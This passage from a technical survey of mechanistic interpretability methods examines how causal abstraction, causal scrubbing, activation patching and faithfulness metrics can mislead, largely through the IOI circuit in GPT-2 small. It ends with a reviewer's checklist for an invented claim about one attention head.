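The three criteria test whether a set of heads is sufficient, but not whether those heads compute what researchers say they do. Swapping the labels "S-inhibition" and "duplicate-token" would not change any score. Causal abstraction also tests the labels, by checking whether a simple algorithm and the network change in the same way when researchers make matching changes to both.

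The main tool is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Richardson and Potts used on BERT in 2020. Let A be the algorithm, V one of its variables, and L the place in the network N that supposedly stores V. For any two inputs, a base b and a source s, the hypothesis predicts:

N(b, with L set to its value on s) = A(b, with V set to its value on s)

For example, one algorithm for IOI uses a single variable, V, which records whether the repeated name was the first or second of the two names at the start of the sentence. The algorithm then outputs the other name. The hypothesis is that the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads store V.

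- The base is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name came second, so the answer is "Mary".
- In one source, Anna and Tom go to the store and Anna gives the drink. The repeated name came first. Putting this value into the base makes the algorithm answer "John", so copying the heads' outputs should make the network favour "John" too.
- In another source, Tom gives the drink. The repeated name came second, as in the base, so copying the outputs should change nothing.

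Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of swap when they studied the S-inhibition heads, though they didn't describe them this way. Swaps from sentences with unrelated names and the opposite position changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −1.96, so the model favoured the other name, as the algorithm predicts. When the names were unrelated but the position was the same, the swaps lowered the difference to 2.45, although the algorithm predicts no change. The algorithm correctly predicts which name the model prefers on average but not how strongly, so it needs a second variable for the name itself.

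The simpler algorithm might have passed a test that recorded only which name had the higher logit. As with faithfulness, the researcher decides how closely the two sides have to agree. Geiger (2025) formalizes such partial agreement and describes activation patching, path patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing all in terms of causal abstraction.

One limitation, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, is that researchers have to guess which variables to look for and where. If they test the wrong places, they can miss a structure that is there. They may also miss it if the network stores a variable in two places and either copy is enough on its own, because swapping one copy then has no effect.

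A hypothesis can also pass because it is too weak. Suppose V is the answer and L is the last row of the residual stream at END. Every swap will succeed because the model computes its prediction from that row alone, but the researcher will learn nothing about how the model chose the name.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis by changing what the hypothesis implies should not matter. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do just as well when any activation is replaced with one from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements at once and measures the average loss.

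The post illustrates this with a small network whose input is three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and a further component, C, play no part. One round of the test could go as follows:

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is "true".
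2. For D, draw an input that also gives "true", such as (8, 0, 4). Here A's check succeeds and B's fails.
3. For A, draw an input whose first number is also above 3, such as (4, 1, 9). Keep the 4, and take the other two numbers that A reads from a random input, such as (2, 7, 3). A therefore receives (4, 7, 3).
4. For B, draw an input whose second number is not above 3, such as (9, 2, 5). Keep the 2 and randomise the rest, so that B receives, say, (6, 2, 8).
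5. For C, use its activation on any random input.
6. Compute D from these three activations and compare the output with the answer for the reference input.

If the hypothesis is right, the output is still "true". If A really checks for numbers above 5, it will fail on 4, D will report "false", and the loss will rise. The procedure repeats this over many reference inputs and rescales the result:

performance recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − model loss)

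Random loss is the loss after shuffling the correct answers. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and values above 100% or below 0% are possible.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers hypothesized that three heads pass important information to the output, and they specified what information the first two heads use and what the third uses. Testing the hypothesis with only the details about the first two heads recovered 88% of performance, compared with 84% with only those about the third and 72% with both. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements (here, up to 51 different inputs in a single run), so it has more chances to fail.

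The second case was induction in a two-layer attention-only model. The textbook account, in which an induction head matches the current token against keys that contain the previous token, recovered only 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens, letting its queries and values depend on more of the first layer's output, and treating three first-layer heads separately. These changes were informative, but some of the gain is automatic, because each pathway added to a hypothesis leaves less of the network to be replaced. A hypothesis in which everything matters would score 100%, so the score is meaningful only when considered with how specific the hypothesis is.

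The method has several known blind spots:

- It can't distinguish features that always occur together in the data. If the first two numbers above were always equal, nobody could tell whether A reads the first or the second.
- It needs other inputs that agree exactly on the relevant feature. These may not exist in a dataset, and for a continuous quantity the method won't accept an input that is merely close.
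- Leaving out components that oppose the behaviour can make an incomplete explanation look better. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers as an example.
- An average can hide errors that cancel. Suppose that the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two random bits is 1, but a poor model always outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. Under the false hypothesis that it outputs the second bit, the procedure may replace the first bit at random. The model is still right half the time, so the hypothesis passes.

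A vague hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing. If researchers treat a whole sorting routine as one node, the test can't show which sorting method the model uses. According to a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a more detailed hypothesis can avoid this limit, because one that divides quicksort into several nodes would fail on a model that uses mergesort.

Causal scrubbing tests a narrower set of swaps than interchange interventions do, but tests them more severely. It never makes a swap that should change the output, so it can't check whether changing a component's value has the predicted effect. One reader suggested adding such swaps, but the reply was that they might push a model into situations that never arise in normal operation. The computation required is also a problem, because the procedure follows every path through the hypothesis separately, and the number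 of paths can grow exponentially.

A score such as 50% or 72% is hard to interpret. Some months after publication, a member of the team commented that they regretted having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers. The member was unsure whether explanations that score this low are good enough for practical purposes or too incomplete to be useful. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later wrote that the method had given mediocre results on IOI and had helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability. In his view, researchers should judge work on model internals by how well it does on practical tasks. Another commenter reported that explanations of a toy model doing modular arithmetic held up quite well, so the method doesn't reject every explanation.

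### Scores that depend on the test

Even the simplest criterion, faithfulness, has no single value for a given circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such test:

- how finely the researcher divides the model;
- whether to ablate nodes, connections or whole paths;
- what value to insert;
- whether to distinguish token positions;
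- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies, including the IOI paper, and no two had made the same choices throughout.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated only the connections outside the circuit, faithfulness rose substantially. When they treated token positions separately, which matches the original hypothesis most closely, median faithfulness was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Ignoring token positions lowered the scores. For whole heads, replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Scores were higher for sentences in BABA than ABBA order, and rose with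 the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after dividing. Suppose that the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 200% and 80%, which average to 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing, and their circuit gets a much higher score if the order is reversed.

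The example also shows that an average can look right when the result on every individual prompt looks wrong. On IOI, results for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Those outliers are weak evidence about the circuit if the full model's logit difference on the prompt is close to zero, but the spread among ordinary prompts can't be dismissed for that reason. Miller and colleagues argue that a good explanation should have low variance, because otherwise researchers may have chosen its components partly so that errors in opposite directions cancel.

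Other circuits were just as sensitive to how activations were replaced. One, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all activations with averages reduces the model's accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduces it to 0%, because the inserted activations always favor a wrong answer. This makes the second method a harder test of a circuit than averaging, which only removes information.

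The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position. Setting it to zero destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection can be left out. ACDC had done poorly on this model when it used replacements from other prompts but its result was compared with the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues compared results with the circuit that matches the ablation used, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

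Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. On IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the components that make the model output a name at all, while mean ablation already supplies that information. This is a reason to prefer one test for a particular question, but it doesn't justify every difference in the scores, because the order of averaging and the number of reference sentences have nothing to do with the circuit's task.

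Performance on the IOI task can also depend on details that the original templates vary freely, such as the object being given. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* generated 300 prompts with eight possible objects. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the prompts in which one person gives the other "the keys", compared with 7.5% of the rest. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%. The study counts any first word other than the correct name as a failure, so the model may have produced a word that isn't a name. If so, the logit difference between the two names could remain high on prompts where the model fails.

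The same study looked for a cause inside the model. Among 24,576 sparse directions in the residual stream before layer 8, the one most strongly correlated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggests that the model confuses two meanings of the word. But when this direction was removed from the "keys" prompts, accuracy fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%, and the direction had the strongest correlation in only one of the five samples. The word's effect on accuracy is well supported, but the first intervention to test this explanation did not support it.

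## What a positive result leaves unproven, and how to report it

An intervention that changes the output as predicted doesn't prove that the model normally works the way the hypothesis says. The intervention may have acted through a route that the model doesn't otherwise use, or a different hypothesis may predict the same change. Since 2023, researchers have found examples of both, some of them on the IOI task.

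### Waking a dormant pathway

Patching a whole head or MLP replaces everything in its activation, but a single fact, such as whether the repeated name came first, may occupy only one direction. Researchers therefore also patch directions. For a direction v of length 1, the patch is

patched activation = a_target + (v·a_source − v·a_target) v

This changes only the activation's component along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can have exactly the predicted effect even when the model does not use that direction.

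Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always x. The first activation has no effect on the output, the second would have one but is always 0, and the third carries the number. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from its run on 5:

| Run | Hidden activations | Output |
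|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the third activation | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the sum of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first activation differs by 4 between the runs. The last patch spreads this difference over the first and second activations, adding 2 to each. The second activation has a weight of 2, so the output rises by 4. Patching either activation alone would not change the output.

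The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 small. MLP 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found it contributes little to IOI. Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to its hidden layer at END. DAS trains a direction until patching it has the effect a hypothesis predicts. The source and target sentences had the two names in opposite orders, so a successful patch should make the model favour the subject. For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

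| Patch at END | Fall in logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden layer of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole row of the residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

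The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 neurons and its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer can't affect the output. The MLP direction fails two checks. It loses most of its effect when those dimensions are removed from it, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model do the task. The residual-stream direction passes both checks.

Two parts of the MLP could in principle both carry the position of the repeated name and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Since such a direction exists even with random MLP weights, finding one is poor evidence that the MLP learned to carry the name's position during training.

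Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the check in the table would also reject good directions. Their example is the third activation in the three-activation network, which everyone agrees is the right direction. When they patch only the part of this direction that can affect the output, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

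The result depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, returns the output to 5. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. This network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

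Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that 4.2% is so low that DAS had failed to find anything in the MLP. They add that a logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. On IOI, however, the average logit difference starts near 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. They also report that no single head in layer 8 could flip the answer (0% for each), although they too find that heads 8.6 and 8.10 matter most in that layer. By the standard they apply to the MLP, DAS would have failed to find anything in those heads either.

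Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need not work for any other pair. It matches only a trivial algorithm that returns the source prompt's answer. This is a good reason not to treat the direction as an explanation, but it also supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that directions with the right effect are easy to find.

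The two groups agree on most of the measurements, and Wu and colleagues would call a confirmed case a discovery about the model's latent causal structure. That is reasonable for someone who wants to steer the model, but the whole-layer patch and the random weights are strong evidence against treating it as a description of what MLP 8 normally does. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch, and checking which components write to a direction and which read from it.

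### States the model never enters

In the toy network, the patch set the second activation to 2, a value no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that interventions routinely create unnatural states, even when each inserted value occurs naturally. Suppose all natural activations for some class lie within distance r of a centre, with one activation r to the right of the centre and another r above it. Copying the horizontal coordinate of the first into the second gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, outside the natural region. Grant, Han and colleagues extend the argument to regions of nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

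They also measured the problem for three common methods: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse dictionary, and DAS. In each case, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the results. If the unnatural part doesn't affect the later layers, a claim about the output can still be right.

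Their example of harm is a small circuit that reads four numbers (a, b, c, d) through three units. A unit outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2: b − 0.5
- unit 3: a + b − c − d

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

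| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted activations produce the class A result the experimenter hoped for, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the score would mistake this for the way the circuit normally recognises class A.

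The second shifted activation uses unit 1, as natural inputs do, so the paper's claim that the intervention succeeds only through a hidden pathway is too strong. The paper's suggested check is also doubtful. It moves the shifted activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, here (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the score drops to 0. But that mixture is not itself a natural activation, and a score of 0 there doesn't show that the original effect was spurious.

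An unnatural state can also cause errors that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class and an input from the surrounding context. When this input is 0.9, the first shifted activation produces the third class, but none of the four natural activations does so unless the input exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only weaker contexts would have missed the error.

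As a partial remedy, the paper adds a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On synthetic data, training with this penalty instead of the usual DAS objective cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. Directions trained with less divergence also transferred better to new classes. But even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway, and the paper offers no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. It recommends reporting the divergence and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

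### Several explanations, the same tests

Suppose that an intervention uses only natural states and the output changes as predicted. Another explanation may still predict the same results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. In all cases, the explanation was not unique:

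- several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour;
- one circuit had several interpretations;
- several algorithms matched the network under interventions;
- one algorithm matched different subspaces of the same network.

A network with two hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. The network computes whether exactly one of two input bits is 1. The first neuron adds the bits, giving 0, 1 or 2. The second outputs 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts twice the second neuron's value from the first's and outputs "yes" if the result is positive.

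One researcher says that the first neuron counts the 1s. Another says that it only records whether there are any, and that the network answers "yes" if there are some but not two. Both accounts still predict the yes-or-no answer correctly when either neuron's value is swapped between any two inputs. For example, if the first neuron is at 2 and the second is at 0, the answer is "yes" on either account. Only the number before the final decision distinguishes them, since it is 2 here but 1 if the first neuron is at 1. A finer score would settle this dispute, but it might not settle one where both accounts predict the same numbers.

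The 13-head and 26-head IOI circuits are a more realistic case, because only the tests that removed further heads distinguished them. Wu and colleagues also accept that a network can implement one function in several ways at once, and they interpret the three-activation network this way.

The experiments by Méloux and colleagues don't show how many rival explanations exist for a large language model, where nobody can list them all. How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention an engineer might make, they are equally useful to that engineer. But a claim that the model uses a particular algorithm requires evidence against its rivals, so researchers should look for an experiment where the competing explanations predict different results.

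### Mappings that do the work themselves

Testing an algorithm with interchange interventions requires a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. DAS uses a linear mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any kind. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a perfect match would give no information about the network.

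With a lookup table, every activation swap can give the predicted answer even if the network never computed the proposed variable. Suppose that every prompt produces a different activation at some layer. The table can list, for each activation, the value that the variable should have on that prompt. To "change" the variable, we use the table to find an activation from another prompt that leads the network to the output the algorithm requires, and insert it. The same problem arises with a probe large enough to memorise random labels.

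Restricting the mapping to linear functions excludes such tables, but the restriction is justified only if models encode the relevant information linearly, an assumption that the test does not check. A restriction that is too tight would miss information stored in another form. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Linear methods can also produce misleading results, since the doubtful direction in MLP 8 came from one.

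Researchers can still test the same mapping on harder or impossible tasks. They can train it on some names and templates and test it on others, as Makelov and colleagues did on IOI. They can also try to match the network to an algorithm it can't be using, or match an untrained network to the proposed algorithm. If the mapping does nearly as well in either of these last two cases, its success on the real model is weak evidence.

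### Stating the assumptions

All four problems concern what statisticians call identification, which asks whether the data would settle a causal question even if there were an unlimited amount of it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to say what they assume when they answer "yes". Economists already expect this of each other. For activation patching, the assumptions they list are:

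- Circuit completeness: the components under study account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits.
- Metric sufficiency: the score reflects the causal property of interest.

A paper would state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports the claim. A numbered section would give each assumption, the reasons to believe it, and a test or at least a description of what would count against it. The paper would also explain how its conclusions change if an assumption fails.

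Lin and Liu's main evidence is one person's audit of ten papers. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four didn't state them at all. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so with caveats. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these counts are not estimates for the field.

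They also had two people classify 30 papers, and they report that none had such a section either. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show what sections the main text contains. The coders agreed poorly on how well papers disclosed assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They found 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The paper is also careless about some details. It says that Wang and colleagues patched ten heads, although their circuit has 26, and criticises them for not engaging with an objection that others raised a year later.

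The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu answer three objections to it. The first is that interpretability is engineering, and they reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature, and they reply that the rule only requires authors to write down what their experiments already assume. The third is that disclosures could become boilerplate. They take this risk more seriously and ask reviewers to look for real tests.

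Different claims also need different assumptions. Claiming only that a head contributes to a behaviour doesn't require the circuit to be complete, but claiming to have found the whole mechanism does, and completeness can be tested. Wang and colleagues tested it, and the large gaps they found were more informative than stating the assumption would have been.

### How certain is the number?

Even if the assumptions hold, an effect measured on a few hundred prompts is uncertain. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) analyses the variance of EAP-IG, the gradient method for finding circuits. Zhang and Wang credit Méloux and others with documenting that attribution results are unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change. A single circuit diagram doesn't show this instability, but repeating the search on fresh samples of prompts shows which connections recur.

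Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a way to put intervals around such scores. The researcher first defines the score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. If each measurement lies between 0 and 1 and the number of measurements n is fixed in advance, then with 95% confidence the true average is within

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the measured one. With 2,000 measurements this is about 0.03. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. A version that allows for constant checking widens the margin to 0.07. A more elaborate one, which takes advantage of measurements that vary little, reduces it to about 0.005 in the IOI experiments.

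The experiments restored sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small and measured how much of the logit difference came back. Every set recovered about 96% to 97%, and 110 measurements were enough to establish a recovery of at least 90% even for the three name movers. This answers a fairly easy question precisely but, as with any successful denoising patch, can't show that the three heads are the whole circuit. The method also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides overshoot.

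Another experiment shows why researchers have to state the set of interventions they used. Asiaee compressed the middle of a network that recognises handwritten digits and swapped hidden values between images. The best compressed version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time at 50%. Both figures are correct for the interventions used. Asiaee says that the paper's intervals address estimation but do not resolve identification.

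Testing many components also raises the risk of false positives. If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the usual 5% level, about seven will pass by chance even if none has any effect. The simplest correction divides 5% by 144, which gives a threshold of about 0.035% for each head. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) alludes to the same problem in neuroscience, where researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity when they didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

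An untrained network is interpretability's nearest equivalent to the salmon. Vig and colleagues used one as a control in their study of gender bias. Makelov and colleagues randomised only one MLP. They also cite earlier work in which some methods for highlighting an image's important pixels gave similar pictures whether or not the model had been trained. A fully random network can be too easy a control because it can't do the task at all. Randomising only the component under study is often more informative.

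In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a sequence of tests called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher fixes a prediction before generating the test data, intervenes with controls and at different strengths, and then tests whether the claim holds in new conditions without further tuning. Bugaud demonstrates the sequence on one mechanism in small recurrent networks. On 300 newly trained networks, the prediction was right in 97.8% of the cases it flagged and found 92.0% of the true cases. Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds set in advance, so the tests can reject hypotheses. Bugaud says the framework applies to any claim about a population of networks. The IOI circuit claim is about one network, so a researcher would have to adapt the first step, perhaps by predicting results on new prompts.

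In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) also want changes to reviewing. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. They propose a public platform for replications, negative results and critiques, guidelines based on what works there, and a record of which claims depend on which arguments. They support these proposals with examples but do not test the system.

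### Reviewing a claim about head 7.3

Suppose a paper claims that head 7.3 in GPT-2 small stores the subject's gender. (The claim and its numbers are invented.) The prompts are "John was late because" and "Mary was late because", and the score is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she". The score averages 3 for John and −3 for Mary. Copying the head's output at the last token from the John run into the Mary run raises the score from −3 to −1.8, a normalised effect of 0.2. A reviewer could ask these questions in order.

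1. What does "stores" mean here? The paper should name the position, the information and the part of the model that uses it. For example, it might say that the head's output at the last token carries the subject's gender and that later components use it to choose a pronoun. If the authors only have a probe that reads gender from the head, they can say that gender is decodable there.

2. Is it gender or something else about the names? John and Mary also differ in spelling, frequency and the people they bring to mind. Swaps between two men's names should change almost nothing, and swaps between "the king" and "the queen" should work too. Without these controls, the head carries some difference between the names in the study.

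3. Could the effect be chance or the result of a search? The authors should give an interval, say how many heads they tested, and repeat the measurement on names they didn't use to find the head. They should also report what other heads do. If head 7.3 stands out only in the original sample, it is a candidate for further study.

4. Does the model need the head? An effect of 0.2 in one direction shows that the head's output can shift the choice. The authors should also put the Mary output into the John run and remove the head on both prompts, allowing for self-repair. If the score hardly falls, they can claim that the head is able to influence the pronoun but not that the model depends on it.

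5. Did they patch the whole head or a trained direction? For a direction, the reviewer should ask for the effect of the whole head, the effect of the part that later components can read, and the result of the same search with the head's weights randomised. If only the trained direction works, the supported claim is that one can steer the pronoun along it.

6. Is the patched state one that the model could enter? The authors should compare the patched residual stream with natural examples and repeat the test in longer and more varied sentences. If the state is far from natural or the effect changes with context, they should describe the result as a response to this intervention.

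7. Would another explanation predict the same results? On IOI, head 7.3 helps to pass on where a repeated name first occurred. It might be passing on which person the sentence is about, with later heads fetching the gender from that person's name. A sentence with both John and Mary can separate the two accounts if the authors change who is the subject while exchanging the names' positions. If the effect follows the position, the head helps to select a person. If the authors can't separate the accounts, they should report both.

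8. Does the head store gender or pass it on? The embedding of "Mary" may already contain it, and the head may only copy it to the last token. Path patching should show which earlier components supply the head and which later ones read it. If gender is present before layer 7, "passes on" is the better verb.

9. How far does the claim extend? The answer should cover other sentence types, names from other languages, and ideally copies of the model trained from different random seeds. A result from one template in one model should say so in the abstract.

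If the invented paper answered only the second and third questions well, it could claim: "In GPT-2 small, on short sentences with one named subject, replacing head 7.3's output at the last token with its output for a subject of the other gender moves the preference between 'he' and 'she' by about a fifth of the full difference."
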